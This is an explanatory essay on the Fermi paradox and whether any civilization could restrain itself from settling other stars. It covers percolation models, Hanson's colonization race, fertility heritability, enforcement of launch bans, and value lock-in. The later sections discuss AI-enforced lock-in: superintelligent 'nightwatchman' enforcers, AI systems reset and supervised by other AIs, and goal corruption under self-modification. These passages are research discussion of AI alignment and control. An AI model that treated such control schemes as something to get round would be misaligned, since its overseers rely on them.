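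Cost could also hold every civilization back. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, suggest that interstellar settlement may be too expensive for anyone. They cite Ashworth's estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at a twentieth of the speed of light would take 6,900 zettajoules, about six years' energy for a civilization of 900 billion people spread across its planetary system. That energy requirement might keep people at home, but it would not stop machines from leaving, since the kinetic energy of Ivliev's ten-kilogram probe is about 150 billion times smaller than the energy needed for the ship.

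One civilization might also impose restraint on the rest. In the zoo hypothesis, which John Ball proposed in 1973, other civilizations have set the Earth aside as a wildlife reserve. Kipping notes that this requires a single culture to dominate the Galaxy, which is hard when messages take tens of thousands of years to cross it. The enforcing civilization would also have to be present wherever somebody might break the rule, so it would itself have expanded. Wright and colleagues raise the same difficulty for "berserkers", hypothetical machines that search the Galaxy for life and destroy it. A force able to do that everywhere would itself be a galaxy-spanning civilization.

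### Whether only restrained civilizations survive

All surviving civilizations might be restrained even if civilizations began with every possible attitude to growth, because the reckless ones might destroy themselves before they reached another star. Von Hoerner's stagnant societies and Haqq-Misra and Baum's slower-growth civilizations could both arise this way.

Restraint would not have to be universal if such a filter stopped the few civilizations that tried to expand. Of 1,000 civilizations with a 99 percent chance of restraint, about ten would try. If each of those had a 93 percent chance of collapsing before it founded a lasting settlement, there would be an even chance that none succeeded. A 93 percent failure rate is high, but it is easier to believe than a 99.93 percent chance of restraint.

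The filter has to act before a civilization has colonies that can outlive it. Wright and colleagues grant that a civilization confined to one planet will eventually die out if its yearly risk of extinction never falls. Hart accepted that one or two civilizations might have destroyed themselves in nuclear wars, but he found it implausible that every one of 10,000 had done so.

Wiley thinks that selection favours expansion, and expects expanding civilizations to win any struggle for the Galaxy, as expanding societies did on Earth. Caution may help a species survive until it can build starships, but selection could then favour expansion, because the civilizations that spread will leave the most descendants. Caution also need not keep a species at home. A species careful enough to avoid nuclear war may also want a settlement around another star as a backup.

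### Colonies that stop

Some models leave parts of the Galaxy empty even though many colonies keep expanding. Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, assumed that ships have a maximum range and that messages between stars take so long that each colony soon develops its own culture. Each colony has a probability P of settling every star within range, and otherwise never settles any. The spread of colonies then resembles percolation, in which water seeping through porous rock either finds a connected path or gets stuck.

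*Quantifying the Fermi paradox in the local Solar neighborhood* (Cartin, 2014) describes how Landis placed the stars on a cubic lattice, where each has six neighbours. Colonists reach a star from one of its neighbours, which leaves at most five to settle. If those five were always empty, expansion could continue as long as one colony in five became a colonizer. On a lattice, however, different routes lead to the same stars, so many neighbours already have colonies. This raises the critical value of P, the probability that a colony becomes a colonizer, to about 0.312.

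Below that value, every expansion eventually stops inside a shell of colonies that don't colonize further. Above it, expansion can continue without limit, but non-colonizing worlds still seal off some regions, which stay empty. Close to the critical value, both the settled and the empty regions can be arbitrarily large. Landis used P = 1/3, just above the threshold, so two colonies in three hold back. This requires far less restraint than 99.93 percent, and it allows colonies of the same species to disagree.

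The result depends on P being near the threshold, and there is no known reason why it would be. The result also weakens as the number of civilizations grows. Wiley points out that several civilizations could together fill the gaps each one leaves, and that two might be enough if P is high.

Other models give mixed support. Cartin replaced the lattice with the real positions of 5,481 star systems within about 130 light-years of the Sun. If ships can travel about ten light-years, a system has six neighbours on average, as on Landis's lattice. Settlers reached the solar system only for some combinations of range and probability, and could occupy many systems without reaching us. Thomas Hair and Andrew Hedman, by contrast, gave each settled system repeated chances to send out colonists. *Centauri Dreams' New Models of Galactic Expansion (2012)* reports that most of their large voids filled in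 over time and the widest they found was about 30 light-years across. Neighbours at the edge of a void that small would have had time to pick up our radio signals.

*A probabilistic analysis of the Fermi paradox* (2020) describes a 1986 argument by Ostriker and Turner, based on theoretical ecology, that competition between expanding civilizations would slow their growth and leave parts of the Galaxy unoccupied for long periods.

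In Landis's model, a colony's first decision is final. Wiley kept P at 1/3 and six neighbours per star but gave each colony a 1 percent chance at every step of switching between colonizing and non-colonizing. Colonies on the sealing shell then sometimes switched to colonizing and began a new wave outward. Any nonzero chance of switching eventually opened every region. Wiley got a similar result by letting colonies die, because dead colonies leave gaps that others can pass through, provided that colonies live long enough for the civilization as a whole to survive. These results support Hart's point about the Vegans, that a barrier of non-colonizing colonies lasts only while none of them changes its mind.

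### Moving stars and short-lived colonies

Stars also move. *Upper limits on the probability of an interstellar civilization arising* (2015) describes percolation simulations of this kind as "timeless", because every star stays where it is and the speed of the ships has no effect. Wright and colleagues accept fixed stars as an approximation for periods up to about 100,000 years, or for fast ships, but the approximation fails over longer periods. Stars near the Sun move relative to one another at about 30 kilometres a second, or one light-year every 10,000 years, so a shell of colonies unwilling to expand would scatter over a hundred light-years in a million years. The same mixing lets very slow ships fill the Galaxy.

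Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues tested the effect with simulations of 10,000 moving star systems. They tried to avoid assumptions about motives, and varied the range and speed of the ships, the time between launches and the share of systems fit to settle. If the stars stood still, a frontier would stall wherever too few suitable systems lay within range. Because stars move, the fastest ones carry their settlements forward at about 100 kilometres a second, so a frontier crosses the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, however limited the ships' range and speed.

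That result assumes that settlements last forever. When Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues gave them limited lifetimes, the Galaxy could settle into a balance in which only some suitable systems have inhabitants. If a settlement lasts Tₛ years on average and needs Tₗ years to launch a ship to another suitable system, the settled share is

X = 1 − Tₗ/Tₛ.

If settlements last a million years and need 800,000 years for each launch, a fifth of the suitable systems are settled at any time. If they need more than a million years, they die faster than they can replace themselves, and the settled fraction falls to zero. For that fraction to be positive but below a fifth, the launch time must be within 20 percent of the settlement lifetime, which would be something of a coincidence.

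The simulations relax this condition. Where suitable systems lie close together, neighbours can resettle one another after each collapse, so small clusters survive even when the formula gives zero. In one run with a few such clusters, a typical system had an 89 percent chance of going a million years without settlers. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also suggest that good worlds may be scarce, since a planet can be habitable without being suitable for a particular species, which they call the Aurora effect after a novel by Kim Stanley Robinson. Kipping replies that the effect should matter much less for self-replicating machines.

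These voids form because colonies die, not because they hold back. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues count a settlement as dead once it can no longer launch ships, or once its culture has permanently turned away from expansion. But their equation then treats the dead settlement's world as free for others to settle. A colony that gave up expansion and lived on would still occupy its world, so such colonies would accumulate instead of leaving gaps.

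A million years is also a short time compared with the age of the Earth. In one example from Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, where 3 percent of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, the Earth has about a 10 percent chance of going a million years without settlers. If settlers arrive at random at that rate, the chance of going ten million years without them is one in ten billion. The explanation therefore requires older settlements to have come and gone without leaving traces we recognize. The researchers consider this possible, since a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left nothing in the geological record. If they are right, civilizations that show no restraint could occupy part of the Galaxy today, and we could not infer from the empty solar system that everyone else has held back.

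## Whether restraint can hold against factions that want to expand

A civilization that decides to stay at its own star may contain factions that would rather leave, where a faction is any group or agent that can act on goals other than those of the whole civilization. If one faction founds a lasting settlement at another star, the civilization has expanded, whatever the majority wanted. Slower growth would not necessarily prevent this, since even the civilizations that Haqq-Misra and Baum describe may be able to reach other stars.

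### How those who leave come to hold most of the territory

The case against lasting restraint rests on selection. Groups differ in how much they want to expand, and their descendants tend to share their wishes. The groups that leave settle the new territory, so over time most settled territory belongs to the descendants of people who wanted to expand.

Suppose 1,000 groups of equal size share a planetary system and only one wants to leave. It founds a colony at another star, and the number of systems its descendants hold doubles every 10,000 years. After 100,000 years they hold 1,024 systems, or 99.9 percent of all settled systems. The other 999 groups still have their home system and may be as rich and numerous as ever.

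Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, distinguishes two meanings of "outcompeted". A group may lose its resources and die out, or it may keep them while its share of the total shrinks. He was discussing competition between beings who enjoy such things as love, art and play and beings who put everything into multiplying, but the distinction also applies to expansion. Expansion can occur even if the restrained are outcompeted only in the second, milder sense, because a restrained majority can thrive at home forever while a minority's descendants fill the Galaxy.

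The spread of farming shows how selection can override what most people want. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, notes that early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. But farmland fed more people, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen this if they could.

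Selection might also favour restraint. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued in 1984 that the distances between stars confine each civilization to a finite system, where only those that give up material growth for non-material goals survive. He expected the Galaxy to fill with "stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilizations". Crowding can favour restraint among people who share limited resources, but a group that leaves for an empty system escapes that pressure, and the open territory there favours expansion.

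### Hanson's race at the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson worked out what selection would do to colonists over a long period. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that each colony decides for itself, and that an empty system belongs to whoever arrives first. Each colony grows for a while and then launches "seeds", which may be ships or small probes. In simplified form, the number of new colonies that each colony founds is

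G = R / (C × A),

where R is the resources it can spend on seeds, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number it must launch for one to survive the trip.

If colonies at the frontier launch 1,000 seeds each and one seed in 100 survives, each colony founds 10 new ones on average, so G is 10. A colony that launches earlier, when it can build only 300 seeds, still founds three colonies and gets ahead of its neighbours. Its descendants become the new frontier, and some of them will cut the waiting time further. This continues until G falls to 1. Lineages that launch even earlier then die out, and those that wait longer fall behind.

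One of Hanson's results is awkward for the sustainability solution because it suggests that slowing growth could prompt expansion. In two of the situations he analysed, colonists whose preferences have been shaped by selection wait until growth at home slows down before they launch, because while growth is still accelerating, they do better to launch more seeds later.

In Hanson's model, colonists who fall behind the frontier hurry to catch up instead of developing the systems around them, so a region they passed through long ago may look empty and hold large unused resources. The model therefore allows for a lone untouched system like ours far behind a frontier, which makes the silence easier to explain. It also predicts a wall of colonization at some distance from us and a shortage of the resources that support the fastest growth.

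In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) gave at least a 5 percent chance that assumptions similar to these would apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants in a million years.

Selection also needs many generations. Colonists who hop five light-years at a time go through 13,000 generations in crossing 65,000 light-years, which gives the fastest plenty of time to pull ahead. If the home system sends a probe directly to each destination, there is only one generation. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's short hops with long-range launches in this way. Long-range launches would preserve the founders' values better, but those founders would still have wanted to expand.

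### Whether descendants share the wish

Nobody has measured whether people inherit a wish to settle other stars. The closest evidence is about how many children people have, which directly affects whether a population can keep its growth low.

In *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, Collins and Page (2018) argue that low birth rates will not last. Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences. Studies of twins and families in modern populations usually estimate the heritability of fertility at between 0.2 and 0.4. In one Danish sample, the 8.8 percent of people who had four or more siblings accounted for 15.1 percent of their cohort's births up to 1994.

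The United Nations assumes that once a country's fertility has fallen, it fluctuates around a long-term average. Collins and Page replace this assumption with an equation that breeders use. If f is the average number of children per woman, the change from one generation to the next is

Δf = h² × (θ − f),

where h² is heritability and θ is the size of the family in which the average child grows up. θ is larger than f because big families contribute more of the children. With the distribution of family sizes that Collins and Page use, θ is f + 1. At their chosen heritability of 0.3, fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman in every generation, whatever its starting level.

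Collins and Page projected 12.4 billion people in 2100, compared with 11.3 billion in the UN's model at the time, and less than a 5 percent chance that the population would stabilize this century. Since then, fertility has continued to fall and the UN has lowered its projection to 10.2 billion. Collins and Page had warned that cultural change could speed up or delay the rise. Eighty years is also less than three generations, so the recent fall is weak evidence about selection over thousands of years.

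A stronger objection concerns the inheritance itself. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that high-fertility parents may have too few children who keep their preferences. Let F be the number of daughters that a woman in a high-fertility group has on average, and r the share of them who stay in the group. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever

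rF < 1.

A group shrinks by 4 percent per generation if its women have 1.2 daughters each and 80 percent of those daughters stay, since 0.8 × 1.2 is 0.96. Even if a quarter of the daughters from low-fertility families join the group, the whole population still declines when low-fertility women average only 0.33 daughters. Arenberg and colleagues also found falling fertility in 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, and in all 16 groups they compared within India.

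Arenberg and colleagues show that selection does not necessarily restore population growth. But for a civilization to stay small for a million years, every group must remain below the threshold, or outsiders must restrain any group that crosses it. A group of 1,000 people that has 1.5 daughters per woman and keeps 90 percent of them grows by 35 percent per generation. If nothing checked it, it would pass ten billion in 54 generations, or about 1,600 years.

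The same condition applies to colonies. In Landis's case of five empty neighbours, one colonizer in five was enough to keep the expansion going. If each colony founds only two others, at least half must want to continue. Colonies that lose interest can therefore stop a slow expansion more easily than a prolific one.

### Other values on the same probes

Carl Shulman, who writes on the long-term future, argues that colonists who care about things other than speed could keep up on Hanson's frontier, even though it seems to leave no room for them. He imagines "Eudaimonians", who want to fill the universe with happy lives, racing against "Locusts", who want only to spread. The Eudaimonians can spread just as aggressively at first and turn to making happy lives once there is little left to claim.

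The Eudaimonians' aims would hardly slow them down. A probe already needs a huge store of technical and astronomical data, so instructions about what to do after the race might add only a billionth to its memory. Shulman suggests that this could reduce its speed by a trillionth. After the Locusts had travelled ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light-year behind. Chance differences between routes would matter far more. The race also has to end, because the expansion of the universe puts most galaxies permanently out of reach, whereas in an infinite race even a tiny handicap would eventually decide the outcome.

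The plan requires great patience, and the probes have to keep their instructions intact for billions of years. If it works, selection for fast expansion need not eliminate other values. But it helps only civilizations that expand. The Eudaimonians postpone what they want and expand as fast as the Locusts, whereas a civilization that refuses to expand leaves all the territory to others. Shulman's argument therefore supports the view that diverse values could survive among expanding civilizations, but not that restraint is any more stable.

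### What it costs to leave

At a hundredth of the speed of light, Ivliev's ten-kilogram probe has 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. That much electricity costs $1.25 million at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. A one-square-kilometre solar collector near the Earth's orbit would receive that much energy in about nine hours. If the launch wasted 99.9 percent of the energy, the electricity would cost $1.25 billion, which a large company could still pay today.

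The payload would be a bigger obstacle for a faction than energy, because it would have to stop at its destination, survive there and build something from local material. We cannot make such a payload at any price. But a civilization that used self-repairing machines to mine its own asteroids would already have most of the technology, and a faction might only have to adapt it.

A single planetary system may also have enough material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, according to a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg that is summarized in *Relativistic Colonization*. On arrival, each probe would copy itself and send probes to every star in that galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg proposed taking Mercury apart to build a Dyson swarm around the Sun, and estimated that building it would take about 36 years. A researcher who had replicated their model objected,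 in a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, that the estimate leaves out refining materials and building infrastructure.

By a rough calculation, the probes themselves would need little of the swarm's power. A ten-kilogram probe travelling at half the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 1.4 × 10¹⁷ joules. A billion such probes would have as much energy as the Sun emits in a third of a second. Braking at the destination could take much more, but even a million times as much would equal only four days of the Sun's output.

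A civilization that grows enormously while staying at home makes it easier for a faction to break with restraint and expand. A faction that controlled a billionth of a full Dyson swarm could supply one probe's kinetic energy in a third of a second, while humanity would need nearly four hours using all the power it now generates. Slow growth can keep small groups from acquiring the means to expand fast, though it does not rule out expansion.

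### How small a leak is enough

Let N be the number of groups able to launch, T the number of years, and p the chance per year that any one group founds a lasting settlement at another star. The arithmetic is the same as for independent civilizations. If the groups act independently and p stays constant, the chance that none succeeds is

e^(−NpT).

The odds that restraint holds are even when NpT equals the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. For 1,000 groups over a million years, NT is a billion, so restraint is more likely than not to hold only if p is below about 7 in 10 billion. A group at that limit would succeed on average once in 1.4 billion years.

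| Groups able to launch | Years | Highest yearly chance per group for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 7 in 10 million |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 7 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 7 in 10 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 7 in 10 trillion |

Because p counts only lasting settlements, difficult travel makes restraint easier. If one launch in 1,000 succeeds, each group can launch 1,000 times as often without raising p. A police force would also lower p, by stopping launches. Suppose each group tries to leave once every 10,000 years, and every unstopped attempt succeeds. In a million years the 1,000 groups make 100,000 attempts. For an even chance that nobody gets out, the police can miss no more than about one attempt in 144,000.

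Groups, like civilizations, may hold back for a shared reason, which makes universal restraint more likely. But if they hold back only because they fear the same police, a failure of the police could lead many of them to expand at the same time.

The chance of leaving may also fall over time. Suppose it starts at one in a million per group each year and halves every 1,000 years. Over all future time, the 1,000 groups would then found an average of 1.4 settlements, and the chance that they found none is 24 percent. Permanent restraint is mathematically possible without perfect enforcement, but temptation has to keep shrinking or control has to keep improving, for example through lock-in, where a rule lasts for a very long time with little chance of change.

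### Why one country's ban would not be enough

If several independent powers can launch spacecraft, a ban on expansion by one of them leaves the others free to settle the stars. Bostrom proposes a singleton as a remedy for this kind of competition. A singleton is a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent threats to its own rule. In *What is a singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) argues that a good singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies may be unable to solve.

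In his 2004 paper, Bostrom explains why weaker measures would fail against agents that care only about multiplying. Error-correcting codes can prevent random changes when a digital mind copies itself, but minds also change as they learn, grow and influence one another. To prevent all unwanted changes, a society might have to forbid experiment and stop developing. Even that would not deal with people who already want to multiply as much as they can. Bostrom therefore suggests changing incentives through taxes and subsidies, and banning the most dangerous kinds of agent. A local power that did this would handicap itself against its rivals, but a singleton would not because it has none.

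Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance, and a moral code that nearly everyone accepts and enforces, so it need not be a dictatorship. A singleton that only had to ban expansion could leave people free in everything except launches and attempts to overthrow it.

Hanson argues in *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* that a world government would have its own reasons to impose such a ban. If it had brought economic competition, overpopulation and changing values under control, independent colonies could undo this by growing without limit, adopting new values and eventually outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the standing of the central rulers. Hanson thinks our descendants may be strongly tempted to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance, but he adds that a single lasting failure can cancel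 every earlier success.

A government that cannot control distant colonies has little to gain from founding them, so rulers may prefer to stay home even if they have no principle against expansion. But this lack of control may attract a faction that wants to live by its own rules.

Assadi considers two alternatives to world government, one of which is voluntary coordination. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided their waters into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat moved one spot along every day, and the fishers enforced the scheme themselves. It suited a place where neighbours could watch one another and a breach meant that someone lost a day's fishing. A breach of a launch ban could be permanent, and it might go unnoticed for centuries.

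The other alternative is that defenders have a strong advantage, so a community can ignore its competitors and live as it likes. This would protect a restrained home system from colonists who had outgrown it, but it would also protect the colonists from anyone sent to bring them back. Easy defence therefore lets some people stay restrained without making restraint universal.

### Whether a civilization can police a ban from home

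Enforcement looks possible within one planetary system. Light takes about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, so police could learn of a forbidden launch within hours. They could wait at the edge of the system or disable the launcher before it fired. None of this would require a lasting presence at another star.

The hard part is finding the launcher. Supplying the kinetic energy of Ivliev's probe over a year would take an average of 1.4 megawatts, about what a single wind turbine can produce. Real engines would need more, but an advanced civilization might have trillions of legitimate uses for energy on that scale. The police would have to inspect factories and spacecraft as well as watch for launches. They would also have to watch comets up to a light-year or more from the Sun, and news from the most distant ones would arrive a year or more late.

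*A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), by the research organization Forethought, sets out what reliable enforcement might involve. It proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI with overwhelming power over the colony the probe founds. This "nightwatchman" would enforce a few rules, such as respect for others' property and a ban on weapons that could destroy the universe. It would also stop any further probe that did not carry a copy of itself. To do this, it might have to monitor every large industrial facility in each settled system.

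The proposal is meant for a civilization that expands, but one nightwatchman could enforce a complete ban on expansion at home, with much the same drawbacks. The surveillance would conflict with some people's ideas of freedom and privacy, and bad rules might be hard to change. A shared flaw could disable identical nightwatchmen everywhere. Using different designs would reduce that danger, but each extra design might have flaws of its own. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal if nobody could guarantee that the machines would enforce only the narrow rules.

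If a probe escapes, the police may still catch it. A probe travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light takes 500 years to cover five light-years. A pursuer ten times as fast takes 50 years, so it can leave just under 450 years after the launch and still arrive first. The pursuer could then destroy the probe and itself, leaving no lasting settlement.

Police can stop an escaping probe only if their ships are much faster, since a pursuer never catches a probe that travels at its own speed. Hanson argues that a home system can overrun rebels only while its wealth and technology are still improving. Once progress slows, later expeditions have little advantage over earlier ones. A civilization that settles into a steady state therefore gives up its best means of correcting a mistake, unless it has already reserved the fastest ships for its police.

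### After the first settlement

The speed of light limits how much founders can control a colony once it exists. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* compares a government of the cosmos to a police force that takes three weeks to respond to a robbery. If a colony 25 light-years away breaks a rule, the news takes 25 years to reach home, and ships at a tenth of the speed of light take another 250 years to arrive. In those 275 years, the colony could have sent its own ships more than 27 light-years further out at the same speed.

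Hanson assumes that even a moderately developed colony can defend itself with far fewer resources than an invader would need. Weapons that destroy a colony from a distance might be within an attacker's means, but their targets could avoid them by moving unpredictably. As the frontier moves farther away, home has less influence over what happens there.

Forethought's answer is to place the enforcer in the colony from the beginning. A civilization could then allow settlements within 100 light-years and forbid any beyond. This rule would limit expansion, but the civilization and its enforcers would already have expanded. A civilization can enforce a ban without expanding only if it stops everyone before they leave home.

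Policing other civilizations is harder still. Kipping objects that the zoo hypothesis requires one culture to dominate the Galaxy, an argument that comes from a 2017 study by Duncan Forgan. A new civilization could develop spaceflight and launch its first probes before hearing of any agreement.

Sagan and Newman suggested a more violent form of enforcement, in which some civilizations build machines that hunt self-replicating probes. According to Kipping, Forgan found in 2019 that such predators generally do not meaningfully reduce the number of probes. Like berserkers, the predators would have to spread between the stars themselves.

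### Three human cases

People have limited their own growth or movement for long periods, though never for anything close to a million years. Tikopia, a Pacific island of about five square kilometres, had nearly 1,300 inhabitants when the anthropologist Raymond Firth lived there in 1928 and 1929. They kept their numbers down through contraception, celibacy, abortion and infanticide. Some young men also left on sea voyages that they were unlikely to survive, so the islanders limited their growth partly through emigration.

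Tokugawa Japan restricted movement more directly. From 1635, the government forbade Japanese people to travel abroad, on pain of death. It also limited the size of ships and tightly controlled foreign trade. The travel ban lasted until 1866, more than a decade after American warships had forced Japan to open its ports.

Countries agreed in Madrid in 1991 to ban mining in Antarctica, and the agreement took effect in 1998. It forbids all mineral activity except scientific research. Member countries enforce it through their own laws and may inspect one another's stations. It has no expiry date, though from 2048 any country with voting rights may call for a review.

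| Case | What it limited | Duration | Enforcement | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tikopia | Population | Probably centuries | Custom and chiefs in a small community | Missionaries and colonial officials discouraged the old methods in the 20th century, and numbers rose |
| Tokugawa Japan | Travel abroad | 231 years | Death penalty, control of ships and ports | Foreign pressure, then repeal in 1866 |
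| Antarctic mining ban | Mining on one continent | 28 years so far | National laws and mutual inspection | Still in force |

Outsiders had a large part in ending the first two. A singleton with no neighbours would not face that danger, so these cases may understate how long it could keep a rule. But one escape would ruin a launch ban, and it did not ruin these rules. A fisherman whom a storm carried from Japan to a foreign coast did not found a new Japanese society there, and a Tikopian canoe that reached another island did not increase Tikopia's own population.

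Two centuries of success is also weak evidence of permanence. If a rule like Japan's has the same chance of ending each year and lasts 231 years on average, it has about a 1 percent chance of surviving for 1,000 years. One case cannot establish the true yearly chance of ending, but that chance would have to be about 6,000 times lower for the rule to have even odds of lasting a million years.

The Antarctic ban most resembles a ban on settling other stars, since it keeps several independent powers out of territory they could enter. Those powers have had little reason to break it, because mining under the ice would be extremely expensive and the same minerals are available elsewhere. A ban on interstellar launches would be equally easy to keep while no faction could afford one, so it would be seriously tested only once launches became cheap.

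## How a rule of restraint could last for millions of years

Even if no faction ever breaks a ban on settling other stars, the ban can end because later generations stop caring about it, a process usually called value drift. The LessWrong entry *value drift* describes it as change over time in the values or goals of a person or an AI system, often in ways nobody intended. A civilization's values can also drift as new members replace old ones.

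### Drift, defection and revision

Suppose a civilization bans interstellar probes because it fears they would multiply out of control. A group that secretly launches one is defecting, though everyone else may still support the ban. If engineers prove that a new design is safe and the government repeals the ban, that is reasoned revision, because people care about safety as much as they did before. Value drift occurs if people gradually come to admire explorers more than they fear probes, without anyone deciding that they should.

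Brian Tomasik's essay *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?* defines goal preservation as the prevention of goal drift, except perhaps where an agent's current goals approve of a change. By this definition, a civilization that repeals its ban after a proof of safety has preserved its goals, but it may still fill the Galaxy. To be sure of staying at home, it would have to keep the ban and obey it even after the original reasons had disappeared.

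If a generation lasts 30 years, a million years contains about 33,000 generations. For the ban to have a 50% chance of lasting that long, each generation's chance of abandoning it must be no more than about 1 in 48,000.

### What old institutions can tell us

No human institution has lasted even 10,000 years, which is 1% of a million. The INSEAD case study *Kongō Gumi* (2023) describes a Japanese firm of temple builders that began in 578 and remained a family business until it was liquidated in 2006. A million years is 700 times as long as the firm lasted. The University of al-Qarawiyyin in Fez, which began as a seminary in 859, is still open.

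These survivors are also rare. According to *The mortality of companies*, studies of Italian, Spanish and French firms support the view that company lifespans roughly follow an exponential distribution. If so, a firm's yearly risk of closing hardly falls with age, even after 1,400 years. States also failed to last in *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of the Old World. Small independent states on large plains collapsed after about 500 years, when they ran out of elite positions to fill, and their successors lasted only about 200 years. The largest empires had few rivals able to conquer them, but all eventually collapsed from within.

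An institution can also last while its values change. Hanson wrote in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill, that firms, clubs, cities and nations seem roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly.

MacAskill has since argued, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), that this record may be a poor guide to the future. The people who ran past institutions died, could not choose their successors' values precisely, and had no reliable way to make an institution pursue their goals afterwards. New technology could remove all three limits. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but always settles in one slot.

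Tomasik puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks that a present trend, unlike past ones, will last. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and concludes that the trend will continue forever. Our descendants' values may differ from ours as much as we differ from that mammal. The historical record is good evidence that ordinary laws and customs would not preserve a ban for a million years, but it is weak evidence about methods that no institution has ever had.

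### Storing a rule without errors

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue a chosen set of values for millions and perhaps trillions of years. The paper argues only that this is feasible, not that anyone would want to do it.

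The institution would need a record of its values that does not decay. Finnveden has suggested storing five copies of every bit and resetting all five each day to the majority value. Suppose each copy has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day. An uncorrected error then requires at least three of the five to flip on the same day. For a petabyte of data, which is 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, the chance of any such error in a billion years is about 1 in 10,000.

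Accidents could still destroy the whole store, so the institution would keep several copies in different places. If there are five copies, each with a 0.1 percent chance of destruction on any day, and the institution replaces a lost one within a day, the chance of losing all five at once in a billion years is about 0.04 percent. This assumes that the failures are independent and that somebody supplies power and new hardware throughout. A worldwide catastrophe or sabotage could destroy every copy together.

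### Asking the founders

A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous. A law against settling other stars may not specify whether a robotic telescope orbiting one counts as a settlement. Finnveden and colleagues would therefore preserve whole minds that could judge cases the founders never foresaw. These could be emulations of human brains or specially designed AGIs. When a hard case arose, the institution would start a fresh copy of the original mind, tell it what it needed to know and ask for a ruling. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution.

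The method assumes that the copy can understand a world millions of years newer than itself, and that those who brief it do not steer it towards the answer they want. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and letting them debate. A majority vote would remove most random mistakes. If each of eleven copies independently has a 10 percent chance of misjudging a case, the majority is wrong only about 3 times in 10,000. But if all the copies share a flaw that misleads them in the same 10 percent of cases, voting does not help.

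Wei Dai, who writes on AI and philosophy, raised this problem in a comment on the paper. He imagined a civilization devoted to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce pleasure twice as efficiently, but the argument relies on a reasoning flaw common throughout the civilization, and the design produces something else. A restrained civilization could likewise fall for a clever argument that some new kind of probe does not count as expansion.

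Finnveden and colleagues considered the extreme remedy of forbidding all reasoning that might plausibly change the institution's values, even if this brought philosophy to a halt. Dai doubted that anyone could build a filter to recognize such reasoning. This is probably less difficult for a ban on expansion than for a goal such as maximizing pleasure, because checking whether a machine has left for another star takes much less philosophy than deciding what pleasure is.

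### Agents that keep to a fixed goal

Someone also has to carry out the rulings. Finnveden and colleagues would give this work to AGIs, which assumes a solution to the alignment problem: how to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend. They suspect an adequate solution is achievable with enough time and effort.

If an aligned AGI's goals are stored in a separate file, copying the file protects them. But if its values are spread across many habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, they might change with experience. Finnveden and colleagues propose often resetting such systems to a well-tested state. Other AIs would supervise and retest systems that need long experience for their work.

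An AI could also corrupt its own goals while improving itself. Tomasik quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that an AI that modifies itself a billion times is bound to go wrong unless it can prove each change correct. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting its goals, the AI would have only a 37 percent chance of keeping them through all billion changes. Tomasik doubts that such proofs are practical, because AGI will most likely come from learned systems whose workings are hard to interpret.

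The institution could avoid this risk by ending technological progress once its systems were good enough. A civilization that wanted to use the whole Galaxy might lose too much by doing this, but one that has chosen to live on the resources of a single star would lose less because it has less use for constant improvement.

A society's goals could still change even if every agent's goals were fixed. In a passage Tomasik quotes, Hanson accepts that AIs with protected values might drift less than humans do, but he expects competition to keep changing which values have the most influence. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that one institution is dominant, much like Bostrom's singleton. To stay dominant, that institution might have to keep others from colonizing uninhabited parts of space, as in Hanson's argument about world government, but it could still send out colonies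 it trusted.

### From ten years to a million

MacAskill prefers the broader term "persistent path dependence", of which lock-in is an extreme case. An effect is persistently path-dependent if it could easily have failed to occur, lasts for a meaningful fraction of a civilization's existence, and predictably changes how good the future is likely to be. MacAskill thinks events within our lifetimes are fairly likely to have such effects.

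Several of his mechanisms do not require constant enforcement. Leaders who never died could keep the same values in power indefinitely. A society that designed its children or its AIs could make them approve of the existing rules, so that nobody wanted to rebel. People might also edit their own minds to make a conviction unshakeable. Any of these could sustain a ban on expansion without a police force watching for launches, provided the design worked on everyone.

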